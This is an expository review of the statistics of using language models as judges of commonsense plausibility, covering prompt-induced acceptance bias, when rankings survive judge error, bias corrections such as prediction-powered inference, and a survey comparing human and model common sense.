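A judge whose labels are too poor to replace people's may still be good enough for comparisons. Bian and colleagues took this position when they asked readers to use ChatGPT's labels only to compare stories with rules. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) offers the analogy of a very strict teacher who marks every pupil down in the same way. The marks are too low, but the best pupil still gets the highest mark.

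On this view, a researcher may report that one model's statements make more sense than another's, but not that 97% of a model's statements make sense. The percentage the judge accepts depends too much on how the researcher sets up the judge, while comparing models under the same setup cancels much of that dependence.

### How the setup changes the acceptance rate

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied how many of the four worked examples in a judge's prompt had the verdict "yes" rather than "no". The judge, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, assessed a small video model's answers to questions about short clips. It compared each answer with a reference answer, then accepted or rejected it.

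With three "yes" examples and one "no", the judge accepted 82.2% of the answers on the NExT-QA benchmark. With the other sets of examples, which had one or two "yes" verdicts, it accepted 55.4% on average. The difference was 26.8 points on NExT-QA and 15.6 on a second benchmark, MSVD-QA. If a paper reported these rates as accuracy, the video model would appear to improve greatly when only the judge's examples had changed. The opposite skew, with three "no" examples and one "yes", had little effect.

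The same examples also went into the video model's prompt, so they could have changed the answers as well as the grading. To rule this out, the researchers looked at 200 answers per benchmark that were identical under every prompt. Two people labelled them, and another language model settled their disagreements. By this standard, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers were acceptable. The published error counts give the following rates for the judge:

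| Examples in the prompt | Acceptance rate, q | s | f | s − f (from unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The three "yes" examples made the judge accept more good and bad answers, raising its acceptance rate by about 30 points. Its ability to tell good answers from bad ones stayed within the range of the other prompts.

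With the other prompts, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2 percentage points of the human rate, but the judge was wrong on 32% to 41% of individual answers. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were about equally common, so they cancelled out in the total. They would not cancel out on a set with a different share of acceptable answers. If 90% of the answers were acceptable, the judge in the third row would accept only about 65% of all answers (0.68 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1).

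The evidence on the "yes" skew is fairly thin. Each benchmark had only one prompt with mostly "yes" examples, and those examples covered a different mix of question types. In a smaller test with one worked example instead of four, "yes" examples again produced higher rates than "no" examples, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA. But rates in that test also varied a lot between individual examples, from 53% to 71% on NExT-QA.

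It is also unclear why only the "yes" skew mattered. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already favoured "yes", so "no" examples first had to overcome this bias. Their figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three cases out of four. They did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have tested the idea.

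### Why the order can still be right

The acceptance rate adds up the good statements that the judge rightly accepts and the bad ones that it wrongly accepts, so it follows from the true rate p and the judge's two rates, s and f:

q = s p + f (1 − p)

The same equation can be written as:

q = f + (s − f) p

The acceptance rate rises linearly from f, when none of the statements are acceptable, to s, when all of them are.

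Now suppose the judge labels two groups of statements, A and B, with the same s and f for both. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other removes the f at the start:

q(A) − q(B) = (s − f) × (p(A) − p(B))

The difference between the acceptance rates is the true difference multiplied by the judge's discrimination, s − f. If s is greater than f, the better group gets the higher acceptance rate, however lenient or strict the judge is. If s equals f, both groups get the same rate, and if s is less than f, the worse group gets the higher rate.

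Discrimination is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so the measured gap between two groups is smaller than the true gap. The judge in the invented 100-item table (s about 0.99, f 0.80, discrimination about 0.19) would accept 97.0% of a group with a true rate of 90% and 95.1% of a group with a true rate of 80%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 1.9 points.

The size of a gap between acceptance rates is therefore no more trustworthy than the rates themselves. A researcher who knows the judge's discrimination can divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap, but estimating discrimination requires human labels. In the story study, a discrimination of about 0.3 would shrink the 6-point lead that the authors found for stories to 1.8 points, close to the judge's 1.9. The match may be partly luck, since the 6-point figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

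Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove a general version of the result. If a judge gives yes-or-no labels, does better than random, and has the same error rates for every system it grades, its acceptance rates will rank any number of systems correctly given enough items, even if the researcher doesn't know the error rates. They also prove that when judges treat their own output differently from everyone else's, the labels still contain enough information to work out the ranking, but only with at least two judges and four systems.

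The result does not extend to scales with three or more grades. Suppose a judge grades statements as implausible (1), plausible (2) or likely (3), and its only error is to give every plausible statement a 3. All the statements in group A are plausible, so their true average is 2, but the judge's average is 3. In group B, 40% are implausible and 60% are likely, and the judge grades them all correctly, for an average of 2.2. The judge therefore ranks A well above B, although B has the higher true average and the judge applied the same rule to both groups. With three grades, a consistent error can affect one group's mixture of statements more than another's. This is a reason to ask for yes or no when the aim is only to rank, even though the answers carry less information about degrees of plausibility.

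### Finding a small gap with a large sample

A gap of 1.9 points is easy to miss. For two groups of n statements each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between acceptance rates is:

1.96 × √[ (q(A)(1 − q(A)) + q(B)(1 − q(B))) / n ]

With 100 statements per group, this comes to about 5.4 points for the judge in the example, so the gap would be too small to distinguish from noise. With 2,800 per group, as in the story study, it is about 1.0 point, so a gap of 1.9 points is clearly detectable.

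If people always matched the standard, they would see the full 10-point gap, and about 330 of their labels per group would show it as clearly as 2,800 from the judge. One human label would therefore be worth eight or nine of the judge's. But at the prices Gilardi and colleagues reported, human labels are about thirty times as expensive, so even this very poor judge would be the cheaper way to find out which group is better.

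A comparison between two groups can be trusted only if the judge makes the same errors in both. Vossler and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample from uncertainty about how good the judge is. More items reduce only the first kind, and an ordinary confidence interval covers only the first kind. If the judge is more lenient with one group, labelling 28,000 statements instead of 2,800 makes the estimated gap between the groups more precise but leaves it biased.

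### What has to stay the same

Researchers control some of the conditions for a fair comparison. They have to grade both groups with the same version of the judge, the same prompt and the same settings. In the experiment with the video questions, a system graded with mostly "yes" examples would have seemed about 27 points better than an identical system graded with the other examples. Researchers risk a similar mistake when they copy an older system's score from another paper instead of grading its output again.

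*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example of the usual precautions. All 20 of its judges had the same length limit and ran at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. The prompts hid which model had written each text.

The items also need to be comparable. If one model answers easier questions than another, its true rate may be higher for that reason alone. The story study avoided this by having every model write a story and a rule for the same questions.

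The equal-error condition, that s and f are the same for both groups, is harder to guarantee. Using one judge with one prompt doesn't ensure it, because the judge may detect some kinds of error more reliably than others.

In an invented example, two groups contain the same share of good statements, and the judge accepts 99% of the good statements in each. But it rejects only 30% of the bad statements in group A, compared with 60% in group B.

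| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, p | 90% | 90% |
| Correct acceptance rate, s | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| False acceptance rate, f | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Good statements accepted, per 100 statements | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Bad statements accepted, per 100 statements | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Acceptance rate, q | 96.1% | 93.1% |

The judge's scores put group A 3 points ahead when it has no real lead. With 2,800 statements per group, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points, so this false lead would be statistically significant. Group B would need a true rate of about 95% for the judge to score the two groups equally.

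A judge with low discrimination is especially likely to rank two groups in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. The judge that shrank a 10-point gap to 1.9 points accepted 80% of the bad statements in both groups. If it accepted 90% of them in the worse group, that group's acceptance rate would rise from 95.1% to 97.1%, putting it just above the better group's 97.0%. The human check in that example included only ten bad statements, too few to rule out a difference between 80% and 90%.

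With a better judge, a ranking can tolerate a larger difference in error rates between the groups. If s were 0.99 and f were 0.10, the same 10-point gap would appear as 8.9 points. The order would change only if the judge accepted more than about 55% of the bad statements in the worse group, instead of 10%. So the quality of the judge still matters to a researcher who only wants a ranking.

### How well rankings hold up in practice

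Thakur and colleagues tested the idea of the strict teacher on nine language models, which each answered 400 quiz questions. People, eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs marked the answers. The human markers were consistent, and on a sample of the answers individual markers agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time.

One of the programs accepted an answer only if it contained a reference answer word for word. It was much too strict, and its scores for the nine models were 10 to 22 points lower than the human scores. Yet it ranked the models in the same order as people did, except that it swapped two adjacent models.

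Mistral 7B, a small language model, was too lenient as a judge, giving scores between 5 and 18 points too high. But its rankings of models had a correlation of 0.98 with people's rankings, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, even though GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people much more closely on individual answers. These correlations are averages over random subsets of six models.

The shrinkage was also close to what the formula predicts. Thakur and colleagues estimated a quantity for each judge that is mathematically the same as discrimination, and Mistral's was 0.70. The highest and lowest of the nine models were 35.5 points apart in the human scores. Multiplying by 0.70 predicts a gap of 25 points in Mistral's scores, and the actual gap was 27.

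Still, Mistral's errors varied across the nine models. People gave two versions of Llama 2 almost the same score, 56.0% and 56.5%, but Mistral gave them 69.0% and 74.8%, widening the gap from half a point to nearly 6 points. This had little effect on the overall ranking because most of the models were much further apart, with human scores from 56% to 91.5%. But an error of that size could easily decide a comparison between groups as close as the stories and rules.

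*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings produced by three judges from different companies: GPT-4o, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Each judge graded the same set of answers, which 13 models had given to 100 university exam questions, on a scale from 0 to 3. The rank correlations between pairs of judges were 0.85 to 0.90, although the judges gave exactly the same grade only 75% to 82% of the time.

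The judges also differed greatly in how well they matched human graders. Over two rounds of human grading, GPT-4o had an average kappa of about 0.90 with people, while the other two averaged between 0.40 and 0.50. The three judges still ranked the models similarly, though the two that differed most put roughly 15% of all pairs of models in opposite orders. Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, since judges can make the same mistake.

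The judges in both studies could see a correct answer. A judge of commonsense plausibility usually has no reference answer and must rely on what it knows, so its errors may depend more on the subject or style of a text. Good rankings on quiz and exam questions give the comparison view some support, but they don't show that the equal-error condition holds for stories and rules.

A ranking may also seem stable because part of it never depended on the judge. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use stored information about people, including their pictures and voices. To check the results, the researchers replaced the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5.6-sol and kept the prompt and procedure the same. The judge graded only the 391 questions that had an answer. A keyword search scored the other 359, where the right response was to decline. One of the two rankings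 they checked combined both kinds of question, so changing the judge could not affect the scores on nearly half of its items.

Vossler and colleagues recalculated rankings on five benchmarks under different assumptions about how good the judges were. The assumptions hardly affected the rankings for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or SummEval, a set of summaries, but did affect them for Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The result was less favourable in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), where the median judge put about one in six pairs of systems in the opposite order from people.

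## The view that human labels must anchor the result

Any ranking from a single judge depends on the equal-error condition, which cannot be checked from the judge's labels alone. Some researchers therefore take the stricter view that a judge's labels cannot be interpreted with confidence, even in a comparison, until people have labelled a random sample of the same items.

### What the judge's labels leave open

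In the formula q = f + (s − f)p, q is the share of statements the judge accepts, p is the share that are acceptable, and s and f are the shares of acceptable and unacceptable statements that the judge accepts. The judge's labels give q but not p, s or f. Suppose a judge accepts 97% of a collection. If it makes no mistakes, 97% of the statements are acceptable. If s is 0.99 and f is 0.80, about 89% are acceptable, and if f is instead 0.95, only half are. If s and f are both 0.97, the judge would accept 97% of any collection, even one with no acceptable statements.

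A judge that usually agrees with people can still make large errors when measuring a system's rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge with 91% agreement can put one system's rate 9 points too high and another's 9 points too low, so it could reverse the order of two systems that are almost 18 points apart.

Adding a second judge doesn't replace human labels either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* had five judges choose between replies from pairs of AI systems in 4,000 comparisons that users of the website Chatbot Arena had already voted on. The votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that winner for 22 of the 23, while GPT-6 Luna reached a clear result for 14 pairs and picked the voters' winner in only 7. A researcher with only Haiku and Luna would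 have seen them agree on a clear winner for 8 pairs and couldn't have told which judge was closer to the voters on the rest. Comparing Haiku with Flash-Lite would not have revealed their single mistake, because both made the same one. The votes record which reply people preferred, not which made more sense, but the same problem applies to judging common sense.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a choice between a noisy estimate from a small set of human labels and a biased estimate from a large set of model labels. The case for human labels is that researchers can calculate the noise and reduce it by collecting more labels, but they can't calculate the model's bias without asking people.

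### What a random sample can show

If people label n items from a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the share they accept is about:

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For a true rate of 90%, this gives:

| Items people label | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points |

The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the labeled sample. A hundred labels are about as informative for 16,800 texts as for 2,800.

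The formula works badly when a small sample contains very few unacceptable items. In the story study, the authors accepted 48 of ChatGPT's 50 stories, and the formula puts the upper end of the interval above 100%. Wilson's method, which avoids this, gives about 87% to 99%. The share of ChatGPT's stories that conflict with common sense could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

### Testing the check in the story study

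Pooling the three models makes the human sample in the story study more useful. The authors accepted 139 of 150 stories and 130 of 150 rules, a gap of 6 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the labels are consistent with either a large advantage for stories or none. If stories and rules were equally good, samples of this size would show a gap of at least 6 points in either direction about 9% of the time.

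This calculation treats all 300 labels as independent. If the stories and rules covered the same 50 questions, a paired comparison might be more precise, but it would require the individual labels, not just the percentages.

Before collecting labels, a researcher can work out how many a comparison needs. The usual target is 80% power, which means that a real gap of the expected size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. The number of items per group is then about:

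n = 7.85 × [ p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B)) ] / (p(A) − p(B))²

| True rates | Items people must label per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 87% and 93% | about 390 |
| 95% and 97% | about 1,500 |

The middle row is close to the observed result. With 150 items per group instead of 390, the human check had only about a 40% chance of detecting a gap that size. It is consistent with the finding that stories are more accurate than rules, but it cannot establish that finding.

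The judge's own comparison covers far more texts, but it depends on the equal-error condition. The human labels are the only direct evidence of accuracy that doesn't depend on this condition, but there are too few of them.

### Inverting the judge's error rates

Human labels can do more than check the judge. They can also correct its acceptance rate. One way is to estimate s and f from the human sample and solve the formula for p:

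p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The invented table of 100 statements gives s = 89/90 and f = 8/10. If those statements are a random sample from a much larger collection, and the judge also accepts 97% of that collection, the corrected rate for the collection is (0.97 − 0.80)/(0.989 − 0.80), or 90%.

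This looks like a success, but the estimate of f comes from only ten bad statements. The interval of 0.49 to 0.94 given with that table came from Wilson's method. An exact method, which is more cautious with so few items, gives about 0.44 to 0.97. The corrected rate changes enormously within that range, even if s stays fixed:

| If f is really | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 97% |
| 0.60 | 95% |
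| 0.80 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 51% |
| 0.97 | 0% |

The formula for p divides by s − f, so a small error in f causes a large error in p when the judge accepts good and bad statements at nearly the same rate.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error:

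[ q(1 − q)/M + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)²

Here M is the number of items the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of good and bad items that people label. A larger M shrinks only the first term. For the 100-item table, the standard error is roughly 8.5 points even with unlimited judge labels. An estimate from the 100 human labels alone has a standard error of 3.0 points, so a researcher would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

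Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 8,000 exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Eight models judged one another's answers, which made 56 combinations of judge and system. In just 6 of them, estimating the judge's error rates took fewer human labels than checking the answers directly to the same precision. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it never took fewer.

The judge's accuracy did not reliably predict these savings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly, and using it cut the number of labels by about 31%, the largest saving. These figures are optimistic because they assume that researchers can find enough right and wrong answers to label without extra effort.

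### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the acceptance rate without estimating s and f. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that judges are biased and using a small human-labelled set to measure and remove the bias. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the calculation is:

corrected rate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge label) on the checked items

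In the 100-item table, the human average is 0.90 and the judge's is 0.97, so the average difference is −0.07. If the judge accepts 97% of the whole collection, the corrected rate is 90%. If it accepts 95%, the corrected rate is 88%.

The standard error depends on how much the differences vary from item to item. Here the difference is −1 for eight statements, +1 for one and 0 for the other 91, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.0 points from the human labels alone. Combined with thousands of labels from this judge, the 100 human labels give about the same precision as 106 human labels would alone.

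A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, it multiplies the effective number of human labels by up to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. For this judge ρ² is about 0.11, so 100 human labels count as at most 112. For a judge with s = 0.99 and f = 0.10, ρ² would be about 0.80, and 100 human labels would count as about 500. Judges can therefore save a lot of human work, but only if they reject most of the bad statements.

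The method is safer than inverting the error rates because it doesn't divide by the judge's discrimination. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the best weight falls towards zero as discrimination does, which leaves the researcher with the plain average of the human labels. But the researcher has to estimate that weight from the same human labels, which adds uncertainty when there are few of them.

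### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove a limit that applies to every unbiased correction of this kind, meaning one that is right on average over repeated samples. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each item is either acceptable or not, and the human labels are correct.
- People label a random sample of the items.
- The correction uses only the labels, not the content of the items.
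- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the items, but no more often than the system produces acceptable output.

Under these conditions, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many items it labels.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a system writes 100 statements, 10 of them bad, and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. The judge might accept everything, in which case its labels are useless. At best, it rejects all 10 bad statements and also rejects 10 good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and 100 human labels combined with unlimited judge labels give as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone.

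This restriction is serious for commonsense plausibility because modern models write mostly sensible text. If 97% of a system's statements are acceptable, a judge that gets 3% or more of them wrong cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The restriction is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many, human labels can be worth up to four times as much, instead of twice. The actual value can be much lower. The judge in the 100-item table makes nine mistakes on a set with ten bad statements, so the limit is 2.2 times, but the human labels are worth only 1.12 times as much.

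In tests on MMLU, an older exam benchmark, the best possible saving in labels was usually well under half. It passed half only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts choosing between two replies, the saving sometimes came close to half but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers increased the saving slightly.

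### Getting more from a few labels

Some researchers accept a small bias in exchange for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate p, s and f together, choosing the values that best explain both the human and the judge labels. They restrict s and f to ranges calculated from the human sample. By default, these are 75% credible intervals, which have a 75% chance of containing the true value if every value was equally likely before the labels were collected.

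With eight of ten bad statements accepted, that range for f is about 0.60 to 0.88. It excludes the values above 0.9 that made the corrected rate collapse in the earlier example, but if f is 0.93, the estimate will be biased. In tests, the method cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

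Another approach is to choose carefully which items people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) draw 20 random subsets and have several other models label every item. They pick the subset in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole collection, and people label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random sample, or gave the same error with 32.5% fewer human labels.

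The method estimates how well a judge's scores track people's, not what share of statements is acceptable. It also depends on the judge's agreement with other models varying between subsets much as its agreement with people does. If all the models miss the same absurd statements, their labels won't show which subset contains unusually many of them. A plain random sample doesn't have this problem.

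### Errors in the human labels

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but people misread statements and click the wrong button. Choi and colleagues show that human errors distort an estimate the same way a judge's errors do. If 90% of the statements are acceptable, and people accept 95% of the acceptable ones and 10% of the unacceptable ones, they will accept 86.5% overall. Labelling more statements won't bring that figure closer to 90%.

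Human errors also make the judge look worse. In this example, a third of the statements that people reject are in fact good. A perfect judge would accept all of those, so its false acceptance rate would seem to be 0.33 instead of 0.

If researchers know how often people make each kind of mistake, they can correct the human acceptance rate with the same formula they would use for a model judge. To measure these error rates, they need items with trusted labels, for example from experts who have discussed every disagreement. A single label per item is not enough to separate human error from real differences in quality. The correction also assumes that each statement has a right answer, which is disputed.

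### Drawing the sample

The simplest way to draw the sample is to give every item the same chance of selection. A researcher may prefer to label a larger share of the judge's rejections, since there are so few of them. This is fine as long as each item's chance of selection is known and the analysis accounts for it.

For example, suppose people label 50 statements that the judge in the 100-item table accepted and 50 that it rejected. About 92% of the accepted statements and 33% of the rejected ones are good, so people would accept about 63% of this sample. But the judge accepts 97% of all statements, so the right estimate of the share of all statements that are good is 0.97 × 92% + 0.03 × 33%, or about 90%.

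Dividing the items into groups can also reduce the error. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by how confident the model said it was, then simulated checking 200 of them. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. When they took equal numbers from each group, the error rose to 4.6 points, because much of the sample came from very small groups.

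Labelling only the statements that the judge seems unsure about, without such weighting, would miss its confident errors, which the check is meant to find.

### Covering every group

The sample should include every system or type of text in the comparison. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a study of hate speech, sampled 100 random texts from each of nine models. People and the judge agreed on 87.6% of the 900 texts. For one model, OPT, most of the disagreements were texts that the judge labelled as hateful and people did not. With 100 texts per model, the agreement rate for each model has a margin of error of about 6 points.

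Fiedler shows the problem with using one set of error rates for two systems. Mistral Large graded biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge's discrimination was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
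| Inverted error rates, shared by both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the judge's error worse and gave an interval far from the true value. With separate human labels, PPI++ got the direction right, but it overstated the lead and its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler advises researchers to report s, f and discrimination for each system, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when discrimination is low or differs between systems.

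Following that advice takes a lot of human labelling. If f is about 0.8, estimating it to within 10 points takes around 60 bad statements. If one statement in ten is bad, people have to label about 600 random statements per group to find that many. Researchers can keep the labelled items and run a new judge on them without asking people again. But a new system produces new text, and prediction-powered inference needs fresh human labels for it.

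### Labelling the sample

Several people should independently label at least part of the sample, because one label per statement doesn't show how often people disagree. They can divide the rest between them, since 300 labels usually give a smaller sampling error when spread over 300 statements than when 100 statements get three labels each.

People and the judge also need to apply the same standard. In the story study, Bian and colleagues marked a text as incorrect if any description in it contradicted common sense. The judge had no such rule, which could explain part of the difference between the two sets of labels.

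Human labellers should not see the judge's answers or reasons. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's arguments can change people's views of what is plausible. They took 100 commonsense questions, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

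People rated each answer on the five-step scale from "impossible" to "very likely" after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, which made 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with 1,000 earlier ratings from people who had seen no arguments. The average changes, in steps on the scale, were:

| Argument shown | Social IQA, correct answers | Social IQA, wrong answers | CommonsenseQA, correct answers | CommonsenseQA, wrong answers |
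|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effect. On Social IQA, they lowered the average rating of correct answers from about 4.1 (above "likely") to 2.7 (below "plausible"). A researcher who accepted answers with an average rating of 3 or more would then have rejected the typical correct answer.

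Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers slightly less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious after all. The rating changes were statistically significant in every condition except arguments in favour on Social IQA.

The researchers also collected 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. The models' ratings mostly moved in the same directions as people's, except that arguments in favour also raised the models' ratings of correct answers. A model that reads another model's explanation before judging an answer therefore doesn't give an independent opinion either.

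People in this experiment read full arguments, and a judge's bare "yes" or "no" might influence them less, but hiding it has no downside. In the story study, the researchers checked only texts the judge had rejected, so they knew its decision on every one. Mixing in an equal number of accepted texts, in random order and without the judge's labels, would have made their agreement with the judge much stronger evidence.

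## Whether there is a right answer to agree with

All three views of the judge treat a label as either right or wrong. But the standard for common sense is what people think, and people often disagree. If half of a population accepts a statement and half rejects it, neither label is an error. The true rate, p, and the judge's error rates have a single clear meaning only if such statements are rare.

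### A survey of 4,407 statements

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) measures how far people share common sense and where language models fall among them. It uses ratings from 2,046 crowd workers, nearly all in the United States, collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2022. Each person rated 50 of 4,407 statements, so each statement had about 23 ratings. The statements came from news stories, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two collections of everyday knowledge for AI research, and people who wrote them on request. They range from "A ball is round" to "Without craftsmanship inspiration is a mere reed shaken in the wind."

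People answered two questions about each statement: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought most other people would. The second question is there because people rely on shared knowledge when they deal with one another, and for that they need to know what others believe. The majority view of a statement is the answer that at least half of its raters gave to the first question, with ties counting as agreement. Each person then gets three scores:

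- **Consensus** is the share of statements on which the person's own answer matches the majority view.
- **Awareness** is the share on which the person correctly predicts the majority view.
- **Commonsensicality** is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness).

For example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The language model Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement, which lowered its consensus score, but predicted that most people would agree, which raised its awareness score.

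The median person had a commonsensicality of 79.4%. Most people's consensus and awareness scores were similar, so the typical person disagreed with the majority on about one statement in five.

Each statement also has a commonsensicality score, which is again the geometric mean of its consensus and its awareness. Consensus is 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 thought most others would, so the statement has a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. The median statement scored 0.70, which is what a statement would get if, for instance, 77% of people agreed with it and 90% correctly predicted the majority view.

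### How the models compared

Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 models, in separate conversations, and scored each model as if it were a person. These are some of the results:

| | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B (the best model) | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
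| Claude 3 Haiku | 58.8% | 64.1% | 61.4% |
| Median person | | | 79.4% |

To compare a model with a particular person, the researchers used only the 50 statements that the person had rated. In this comparison, 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median, and Mixtral-8x22B ranked above 64.5% of people.

The scores measure how closely a model resembles this group of people, which is not quite the same as measuring its knowledge of everyday life. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, outscored GPT-5, the newest model in the study. GPT-5's awareness was nearly 8 points higher than its consensus, so on at least that share of statements it correctly predicted what most people thought but gave the opposite as its own answer.

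Some explanations from another model, GPT-4o, suggest how this can happen. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly asked it whether it agreed that "People open a window when they feel hot", its answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no. The explanation given for answering no was that some people use fans or air conditioning. This is true, but most readers would take the statement to be about what people often do.

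The scoring may also favour people, because the majority view came only from human votes, including the vote of the person being scored. Any such advantage explains little of the result. When the researchers recalculated each model's scores with its own vote added to the human ones, every model's commonsensicality rose by 1 to 2 points, and the order of the models hardly changed. One more model, an early 2024 version of GPT-4, would then pass the human median, leaving 24 below it.

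In a separate test, the researchers treated each model as a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, they counted this as 95% of an imaginary population agreeing. They then calculated each statement's commonsensicality in that population and compared it with the human score. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human participants.

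This comparison somewhat favors the models, because they were measured against all 23 human ratings per statement, while each half of the human sample had only about 12. By a standard formula for the effect of sample size, the ratings of two groups of 23 people would correlate at about 0.75.

But a model could be a good judge and still have a low correlation here. A statement's commonsensicality depends on how much people agree about it, so a statement that 95% of people accept has the same consensus as one that 95% reject. Many of the models gave almost every answer a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that did this and was right every time would give nearly every statement a commonsensicality score close to 1, and the correlation between its scores and people's could be close to zero. The result is more a reason not to treat a judge's confidence as the share of people who would agree.

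### Benchmark answers that people do not favour

Benchmarks can hide disagreement because they usually give each question one official answer. In a 2024 study, Palta and colleagues had people separately rate each possible answer to 250 multiple-choice questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. For more than 20% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating was not the official one.

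One question says that Ash retook a failed test and made up for it, and asks how Ash will feel. Five people rated each answer from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| Accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
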